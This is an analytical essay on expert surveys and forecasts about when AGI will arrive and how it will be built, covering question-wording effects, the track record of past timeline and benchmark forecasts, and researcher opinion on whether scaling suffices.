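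The largest wording effect in this literature concerns human extinction. In a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute compared two ways of asking how likely extinction is by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they filled in the blank in "1 in X" and were shown examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard puts the difference at a factor of 750,000 and uses the result to argue that the wording of a survey question can largely determine the answer.

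The respondents were not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues describe them as lay people with college degrees, and the question as one about existential risk from AI. They suggest that researchers, who are used to numbers, might be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody in the AI Impacts surveys saw the "1 in X" version. The comparison also changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them caused the difference in answers.

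An author of the institute's expert-panel report replied to Bouchard that the problem is one of measuring very small probabilities, whereas framing usually refers mainly to how a question is phrased. The reply is partly convincing. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely and is asked for a percentage may write 1 or 5 to mean "small", because percentages below 1 need decimals, which few people use in daily life. Most questions about the date of AGI ask about the middle of the scale, where people readily understand numbers such as 40% and 60%. But respondents sometimes have to report tiny chances of AGI, as they did with the 0.01% for all occupations in 20 years, and a thousandfold difference between two such answers shouldn't be taken literally.

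Researchers do give inconsistent answers to extinction questions, but the inconsistency is much smaller. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked 1,321 people for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked another 661 for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause it. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The medians were 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, and the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The doubling of the median probably overstates the effect, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

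### Opinions about things that don't exist

Some people will answer a survey question even if they had no view before hearing it, and the wording affects how many do. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed with repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but fewer than a tenth did when the interviewer first offered an easy way to say that they had none. When the Washington Post repeated the exercise in 1995, about four in ten gave an opinion. The share rose when people were told that President Clinton or Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, presumably because they then had something to reason from.

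Polls about AGI share some of the conditions that produce such answers. AGI has not been built, respondents are paid, and the 2022 form has boxes for years but none for "don't know". People could skip almost every question in 2023, yet on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, which asked for the number of years until AI researchers could be automated, got answers from 90%. The Cincinnati results suggest that fewer people would have answered if there had been an explicit "no opinion" box. Nobody can say which way the median would then have moved, because the people who chose that box might otherwise have guessed early dates or late ones.

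Expertise doesn't necessarily protect against this. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with made-up financial terms. An AI researcher may likewise feel that someone in their position should have a date for AGI.

The analogy fails in other respects. The Public Affairs Act didn't exist, so the people in Cincinnati could know nothing about it. AI researchers know how quickly their systems have improved and what those systems still can't do, and both are relevant to when AGI will arrive. They also read a definition before answering. A date question also lets them express ignorance, which a choice between "agree" and "disagree" does not. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive can give it a 10% chance within five years and a 90% chance within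 three hundred. A forecast of how many parameters AGI will have is closer to the Cincinnati case, because respondents can't know whether it will have parameters in the relevant sense.

### Treating wording as part of the uncertainty

Defenders of these polls can reply that every survey has wording effects, and that a measured effect is much less dangerous than an unknown one. The institute's author argued roughly this to Bouchard, saying that framing always has an effect and that LEAP would test for it. Bouchard's own point, that nobody can tell how much a question biases the answer until they've tried another version, is a reason to run more of these experiments.

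Accounting for wording would mean publishing the 2023 forecast as a range instead of a single year: even odds by 2040 if people give years, by 2057 if they give probabilities, and by 2116 if they think about occupations first. AI Impacts averages the first two formats to get 2047, its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the one most people quote. It gives the occupation question no weight in that date, although it asked in several ways in 2016 to reduce noise from unknown framing biases. The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect the effect of wording, because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average response to one set of questions. A larger sample would narrow that interval without reducing the gap between 2047 and 2116.

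Even the wider range covers only the wordings that somebody has tried, and the true date doesn't have to lie inside it. Changes in the forecasts over time may be more reliable than the dates themselves, because a constant bias cancels out when the wording stays the same. From 2022 to 2023 the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, and by the end of 2024 they had moved another 5 and 18 years earlier. From 2016 to 2022, though, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 26 years later, so whether researchers seemed to have grown more optimistic about the pace of AI over those six years depends on which question is used.

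## How accurate have researchers' forecasts of dates been?

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom reprint the five points on his graph: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62%, so they were probably numbers of people, which would mean that 62 of the 67 answered. If so, 18 people wrongly expected such a machine by 1992.

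Another 19 chose fifty years, which ran out in 2022. They were wrong too, unless one counts the early chatbots as AGI, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did a year later. The other 25 chose "more than fifty years", an answer that will be right whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2500, so they risked much less than the people who chose a number. The median answer was fifty years, which will look like a near miss if AGI arrives soon and a bad one if it takes another century. (Michie also asked about the risk of machines taking over. About half of those who answered called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial, but without a date nobody can score them.)

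The next group, 123 people at the AI@50 conference in 2006, was far more pessimistic. They estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than fifty years, and another fifty said never. Those hundred people will have been wrong if such a machine exists by 2056. Only six said within ten years, and they were wrong. Also at the conference, 16 of 89 people said that science already understood the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate thought, or would within ten years. Nobody could build such a simulation in 2016, so their forecasts also seem to have been too early.

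Later pollsters asked for probabilities, and the earliest dates in their polls have also passed. The median respondent at AGI-09 gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020. According to AI Impacts, the organisers told respondents who asked about the test to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might fool someone for five minutes. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022. Neither event happened in time, but this is little evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because events given a well-calibrated 10% chance should happen only one time in ten. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% has a squared error of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% has one of 0.0001, so they score almost equally well on a single question. The next such date is 2027, since respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by then.

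### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Critics often say that researchers always put human-level AI about twenty years away. They usually cite *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts' and from old predictions that had already failed.

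In 2015, Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the result of the comparison between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering is a separate finding, but the database may exaggerate it because people choose whether to publish predictions, and someone who thinks AGI is 150 years away has little reason to write an article about it.

Polls reduce this problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask. If researchers always predicted that AGI was the same number of years away, the last column of this table would stay about the same.

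| Poll | Target | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006, AI@50 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 or never | More than 50 |
| 2009, AGI-09 | Passing a Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011, Winter Intelligence Conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
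| 2016, AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, AI Impacts | Same as 2016 | 2042 | 18 |
| April–May 2026, LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| April–May 2026, LEAP superforecasters | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |
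| October 2026, Cybernews | Wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029–31 | 3–5 |

Poll respondents have given even odds of AGI arriving within periods ranging from less than five years to more than fifty. In every poll before 2023, the period was longer than 25 years, so polls don't show the clustering found in published predictions. The range is partly due to differences in what the polls asked and who answered, but even in the four AI Impacts polls, which all used the same definition, the period ranged from 45 years down to 18.

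Only those four rounds form a series, and the last should be interpreted with some caution. Its forecast of 2042 was already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published it. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and 10% of the recipients replied. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds respondents.

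The move from 2042 to LEAP's 2050 does not show that experts have grown more cautious. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine that met the AI Impacts definition could do all of that, as well as physical work, for less than a human costs. The LEAP target is therefore easier, except that the system must be on sale and most of the panel must recognise it. A consistent group would normally give the LEAP target an earlier date.

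LEAP's date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 on the assumption that this happens. To find the year of even odds without the assumption, let G(t) be the probability that agreement comes by year t, given that it comes before 2100. The year needed is the one where

0.8 × G(t) = 0.5, so G(t) = 0.625

The experts put G at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation gives 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it is 15 years later than the AI Impacts date for a machine that is harder to build. Some of the difference may be the time respondents think the panel will need to agree, and the rest presumably comes from asking different people a different question.

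The October 2026 poll is the weakest in the table. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. Only 3.9% said that AGI was impossible, compared with the 41% who chose "never" at AI@50. The sample is tiny, but the poll did offer "it already exists" as an answer.

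### Milestones that have come due

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, and some of these forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. The table compares some of the forecasts that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected in 2016 with what happened. The tasks had no formal resolution criteria, so the outcomes are approximate.

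| Task | Even odds by, in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not done by then |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not done by then |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | Done by about 2022 |
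| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Done by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on a past paper |

The researchers' forecasts were too late for code, essays and mathematics, and too early for laundry and Angry Birds, a video game that requires a feel for physics. The largest error by far was the Putnam forecast, which was about 25 years too late, even after allowing for the fact that DeepSeek's model wasn't tested under competition conditions.

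Researchers' later revisions partly follow the same division. Between 2016 and 2023, their forecast dates moved later for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, whose jobs involve handling things or dealing with customers in person, and earlier for AI researchers. But the task forecasts as a whole fit this division less well. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023, including some tasks that AI could already do.

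Writing simple Python code is the clearest case. In 2022, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing it by about 2027, three years later than the date the 2016 respondents gave. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and people were soon using it to write short programs. Yet the 2023 survey's forecast was later still. AI Impacts had kept every old task in the survey, whether or not AI had already done it, and the respondents had published at leading AI venues.

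Some of the strangeness comes from the method. The gamma curves that AI Impacts fits to the answers cover only times after the survey, so their average can't give a date before it. A strict reader could also have found faults in ChatGPT's code. But neither explains why the forecast date moved later in a year when AI systems got much better at programming. Many respondents probably didn't know how good the best systems were at a task outside their own research. If so, their answers were poor evidence about the present as well as the future.

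Mistakes also show up sooner when a forecast is too late than when it is too early. If researchers expect a machine to do a task in 2050 and one does it in 2025, the mistake is clear in 2025, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2033 was too early until that year arrives. In 2023 respondents expected machines to do all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. Anyone who checks those forecasts in 2026 will therefore find mostly tasks that machines did sooner than expected, even if half of the dates eventually prove too early.

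### Questions with a closing date

A question about a test score on a given day avoids this bias, because forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low can both be checked on that day. The best set of such questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

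Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did much better than expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to these outcomes.

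| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad, the squared error is about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by answering 50%. The failures in the four rows are not independent, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to get every row wrong.

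Superforecasters did worse on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. One plausible reason is that superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, which works well for wars and epidemics but led them to underestimate a technology that was speeding up.

Forecasts seem to be more accurate over shorter horizons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. An earlier group of forecasters had done much worse on the same benchmark, with OpenAI's o3 passing their median forecast a year early. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity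 exercises, the forecast was about 20 percentage points too low.

LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be scored yet, but those for one question already look likely to be too low. In April 2026, by METR's measure, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about an hour and a half. The median expert forecast that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

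The experts' forecast implied that the figure would double roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would rise from the Mythos result to about six and a half hours by the end of December. For 3.4 hours to be right, growth would have to almost stop. That could still happen, because METR's estimates are noisy and progress comes in jumps as new models are released, but the best result can't fall before the question closes.

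The forecasts differ more for longer tasks. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The same panel also forecast 2030 scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect a score of at least 60%, and that the median forecasts are lower. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is well behind the pace of progress. That warning is reasonable, but the forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

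There is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, since their errors run in that direction even on questions that close on a fixed day. The evidence is weaker for AI in general, because pollsters choose benchmarks that current models can make some progress on, and companies then compete to raise the published scores. Forecasters were too optimistic about laundry folding, which robots failed to master by the forecast date.

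### Does accuracy on near questions carry over?

If people who forecast benchmarks well also agreed on when AGI will arrive, their dates would deserve extra weight. Epoch AI found that, in the 2025 results, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what follows from them. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away. Two forecasters could both predict the score on OSWorld perfectly, even if one believed that high scores would soon lead to AI that does research by itself and the other believed that real jobs contain obstacles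 that no benchmark measures.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a result can settle:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if AGI is near ÷ probability of the result if AGI is far)

Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far. They then see a benchmark result that had a 30% chance of occurring if AGI is near and a 25% chance if it is far. The odds that AGI is near go from even to 6 to 5, which raises the probability from 50% to about 55%. It would be much more useful to ask a question on which the two camps expect very different results, such as whether AI will complete a months-long research project without help by a given year.

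Questions about the near future are also better defined. Someone who wrongly predicts an OSWorld score learns how far off they were and can adjust their next forecast. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2047 gets no such feedback for two decades. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores can show that a person follows the field closely and reasons sensibly about probabilities, which are good reasons to prefer their AGI date to that of someone who does neither. The person could still be wrong about the obstacles between a high score and AGI, which benchmark forecasts don't test.

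The tournament results weaken the argument of people who expected AGI to arrive late because they were confident in 2022 that AI would improve slowly. The superforecasters seem to have accepted this. In 2022 they thought rapid gains on benchmarks and in mathematics were less likely than the experts did, but in 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

### Are the moving dates a sign of learning?

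A date that moves can be a good sign, because forecasters should respond to news and even to its absence. Suppose someone in 2016 thought that HLMI had the same small chance of arriving every year, and a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. After eight uneventful years they would still put the 50% date 45 years ahead, so it would have moved from 2061 to 2069. The AI Impacts date moved to 2042 instead. Respondents must have seen something in those years that they hadn't expected, and the benchmark results suggest that they had good reason to change their forecasts.

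The moves also look smaller when expressed as probabilities. In 2022 the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, while the 2023 forecast gave 50% for the same year. The date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, but the probability for 2047 rose by only about 17 percentage points. The forecast probability rises slowly that far out, so a small change in opinion moves the date by many years.

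Even so, the revisions don't fit together well. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour moved much more, which would be hard to explain if dates for AGI rested on expectations about particular abilities. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that one general system could learn many tasks at once, which would bring HLMI closer without changing the date of each task much. But full automation includes surgery and truck driving, for which ChatGPT was much weaker evidence.

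The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although language models had improved enormously and AI authors were the people best placed to notice. Then it jumped in the 16 months that included ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues, so the new respondents didn't cause the jump. Researchers may have reacted more to a widely discussed product than to results in their own field. In all three surveys up to 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, and it's hard to see what technical knowledge would account for that.

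The best evidence comes from asking the same people twice, because when different people answer each time, a change in the average could reflect either learning or a change in who answered. LEAP asked participants in 2025 and again nine months later how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

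This might be learning, since most people changed their answers a little and the group that had underestimated AI more in 2022 changed theirs more. By contrast, the researchers polled about HLMI in 2016 and again in 2019 pushed their date back by 14 years. But a ten-point scale leaves less room for large changes than a forecast of a year does, and nine months is a short time. The institute could ask the same panel again for the year of AGI and compare each person's revisions with the benchmark results published in between.

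## What have polls said about the design of AGI, and how have the answers held up?

The systems developers have already built provide some evidence about AGI's design. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from large neural networks trained on text. In training, the network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned to write, translate and answer questions this way. Developers later added reinforcement learning, first to make models follow instructions and then, from about 2024, to improve their reasoning. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the steps that led to correct answers are made more likely.

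Respondents who expected something like this were right about the past few years, but AGI may have a different design, so none of the answers about AGI itself can be checked yet. Recent progress has not supported the prediction that AGI will be a software copy of a human brain, but that prediction could still turn out to be right.

### Which approaches would contribute most?

The 21 people who answered the AGI-09 questionnaire in 2009 could choose from eight kinds of software for the first AGI. Seven were single paradigms: formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic (reasoning with statements that are only partly certain), evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded knowledge base, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. The eighth was an integrative design combining several paradigms. According to AI Impacts, a strong majority thought integrative designs were more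 likely than narrow technical approaches to make a critical contribution.

The same people were asked about the first AGI's body, and whether AGI would need quantum computing or hypercomputing (hypothetical machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can). Language models have progressed on conventional chips and mostly without bodies, which so far favours people who expected minimal embodiment and saw no need for quantum computers. How much of a body AGI needs also depends on whether its definition includes physical work.

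In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at the Winter Intelligence Conference who would build the first human-level machine and how closely it would resemble a brain. The question about resemblance allows for any design, but the answers are hard to grade, because two people could know everything about a machine and still disagree about how brain-like it is. A language model, for example, is a neural network whose units are loosely modelled on neurons, but it trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

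Müller and Bostrom asked the most detailed question in 2012–13. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that they thought might contribute the most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that integrate several abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from neuroscience | 42.0% |
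| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Another known method | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
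| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets best match recent progress, and they came fourth, fifth and sixth. On average, 37% of respondents ticked each of them, compared with 28% for the average option on the list, so the group did somewhat better than chance. Respondents already had some evidence for neural networks, because one had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012. But more respondents, 44% on average, ticked cognitive science, cognitive architectures and neuroscience, which have contributed much less directly to language models. Cognitive science arguably deserves some credit, because reinforcement learning has roots in the psychology of animal learning. Respondents were right, at least so far, to rate Bayesian nets and swarm intelligence low.

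Some of the ticks are hard to take literally. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only seven said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Unless they skipped the date question, more than 20 people must have named a year for HLMI while also saying that no method would help to build it. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

Whole brain emulation, copying the structure of a particular brain into software, was the only option on which the four groups differed significantly. In the AGI conference group, 46% ticked it, but none of the 29 people in the group of most-cited AI authors did. Müller and Bostrom had hosted those conferences in Oxford, and Bostrom had co-written a roadmap to brain emulation in 2008, so attendees were probably more familiar with the idea than the other groups were. Recent progress favours the most-cited authors' view,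 since nobody has emulated a human brain and language models don't depend on it.

Müller and Bostrom also looked for a link between the approaches respondents ticked and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting. That is odd if respondents based their dates on how they expected AGI to be built. Someone who thinks AGI requires brain emulation should base the date on progress in brain scanning, while someone counting on faster hardware should base it on progress in chips. A weak link could have gone unnoticed in 170 questionnaires, but the result suggests that many respondents' dates didn't depend much on the design they had in mind.

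### What a fixed list leaves out

Reinforcement learning appears on neither list, although researchers had been working on it for decades. A respondent in 2012 who foresaw its importance could only tick the box for other known methods. Almost a quarter ticked it, but nobody can tell how many meant reinforcement learning.

A pollster can add an existing method that the list left out, but not one that nobody has invented. Respondents in 2012 could not have ticked "transformer", because researchers at Google introduced this type of neural network in 2017. A transformer assigns a weight to each earlier token when it predicts the next one, and nearly all large language models now use this design. A third of the respondents ticked the box for methods that nobody knew yet, and they can fairly claim to have been right. So can the 39.6% who ticked "artificial neural networks", because a transformer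 is one. Which group deserves the credit depends on how specifically the grader describes the design.

Ticking "unknown" is a reasonable way to admit that the list is incomplete, but the answer gives a reader almost nothing to plan with. It would also be hard to prove wrong, because any project large enough to produce AGI will probably use some technique that nobody had thought of in 2012.

The integrative option from 2009 is almost as safe. Seven paradigms can be combined in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways, if a paradigm on its own counts as one of the ways. Only seven of these are single paradigms. The other 120 are mixtures, and "integrative" covers all of them. Someone who chose "formal neural networks" was betting on one possibility in 127, while someone who chose "integrative" was ruling out seven. (The 127 possibilities aren't equally likely, so these figures measure how much an answer covers, not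 how probable it is.)

GPT-3 was close to a pure neural network with a single training objective, so in 2020 the majority who favoured integrative designs seemed to have backed the wrong approach. A current system may combine a network like GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, web search and a program that runs code. Supporters of integrative designs can say that this is what they meant. Sceptics can answer that nearly all of the system's ability still comes from the network and that the other parts are secondary. Both descriptions are accurate, and the 2009 question doesn't let us choose between them.

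Such an answer can be graded only if the pollster names a result that would count against it. For example, respondents could estimate how far AGI's test scores would fall if its developers removed every component whose rules people had written by hand. Those who expect a true mixture should predict a large fall, while those who expect a neural network with minor additions should predict a small one. But only the developer could run this test, and companies now publish little about how their best models work, so forecasts of AGI's design could stay ungraded even after AGI exists.

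### Is scaling enough?

Since 2020 the main dispute about design has been whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods with more computing power and data. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put a version of this question to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

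Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement on a four-point scale that had no neutral answer. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 12–19 points too low |
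| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 12–19 points too low |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science from the last 50 years | 61% | 12–19 points too low |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from other relevant sciences | 82% | 53% |

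The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Part of it may come from how people recorded their guesses. They chose one of five bands, such as 0–20% or 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. Someone with no idea would naturally choose the middle band, which counts as 50%, so an average of 47% could reflect ignorance as much as a false belief. But ignorance can't explain why people thought the scaling view was more popular than the view that linguistic structure is necessary, which had about three times as much support.

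The more likely explanation is that supporters of scaling were more visible than their numbers justified. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models didn't reflect what most researchers thought. Anyone who had asked a few language researchers in 2022 what their field believed would probably have been misled. This is a reason to be cautious about LEAP's forecasts of its own panel's future opinions, since the language researchers misjudged even their colleagues' current opinions.

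Since 2022, larger networks and more reinforcement learning have enabled language models to write working programs and solve olympiad problems. This progress supports the view of the 17% more than that of the sceptical majority. But the statement the 17% agreed with is extreme. It covers *any* important problem in NLP and allows for all the computing power and data that could exist this century. A single important problem that scaling couldn't solve would make it false, and people who disagreed may have had just one such problem in mind. It's also unclear whether today's reinforcement learning counts as an "established existing technique" from 2022.

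Half of the respondents thought that some problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar. This claim looks weaker now that language models translate and summarise well without such diagrams, but it isn't refuted, because it would be true if even one important problem required explicit structure. The statement about the most-cited systems is the only one in the table with a clear deadline. Michael and colleagues were surprised that 61% agreed with it. In their view, even the most-cited systems of 2022 took little more from cognitive science than rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all much older than 50 years.

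The complaint that the field focuses too much on scale isn't a forecast, and progress can't prove it right or wrong, because a method can work well and still get too much attention.

When respondents were asked separately where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose "problem formulation and task design", the most popular answer. Only 12% had guessed that it would come first, as respondents had expected their colleagues to favour scaling hardware and data. This category is also broad enough to make grading difficult. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs both well-designed problems and a lot of computing power, so people who chose task design and people who chose scaling could both cite its success as support for their answer.

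Respondents' general attitude to language models seems to have influenced these answers. Those who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to believe in scaling (a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match) and less likely to think linguistic structure necessary (−0.38). In the United States, 61% thought such a model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, so a more representative sample would probably have been more sceptical of language models.

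### The AAAI survey

A later survey asked about AGI directly. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes how a panel of 24 experienced researchers reviewed the field for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. The panel also surveyed the society's wider community, and AAAI (2025) reports 475 responses. Of the respondents, two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

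The best-known result is that 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This figure comes from the 475 survey respondents, not the 24 panel members, and may not include all 475. Only slightly more than 55% of respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and the AGI questions may have been optional too.

Journalists soon changed the claim. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% doubted that scaling up *large language models* would lead to AGI. Brodsky wrote in *Beyond big models*, on IBM's website, that most of the researchers believed *deep learning alone* wasn't enough. Both claims differ from the original, which was about "current AI approaches". In early 2025, those included systems that combined language models with search or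 formal logic. A researcher could think that language models will never be enough and still expect a scaled-up combination of existing methods to succeed. Another could doubt every existing approach and still think that the missing idea will be a new kind of deep learning.

We can't tell from any of the three versions how far away AGI is. The 76% would include both someone who thinks scaling needs one more modest invention and someone who thinks the whole field has taken a wrong turn. Most of the language researchers in 2022 doubted that scaling would be enough, but 57% of them also agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, which is compatible with that doubt.

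Researchers also gave computing a lot of credit for past progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked people to imagine that the previous decade had provided only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, funding, work on training data, better algorithms and cheaper computing. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most. The answers are noisy, and suspiciously many people chose 0% or 100%, perhaps because they misunderstood the question. Someone can consistently believe that cheaper computing drove the last decade's progress and that it won't be enough for AGI.

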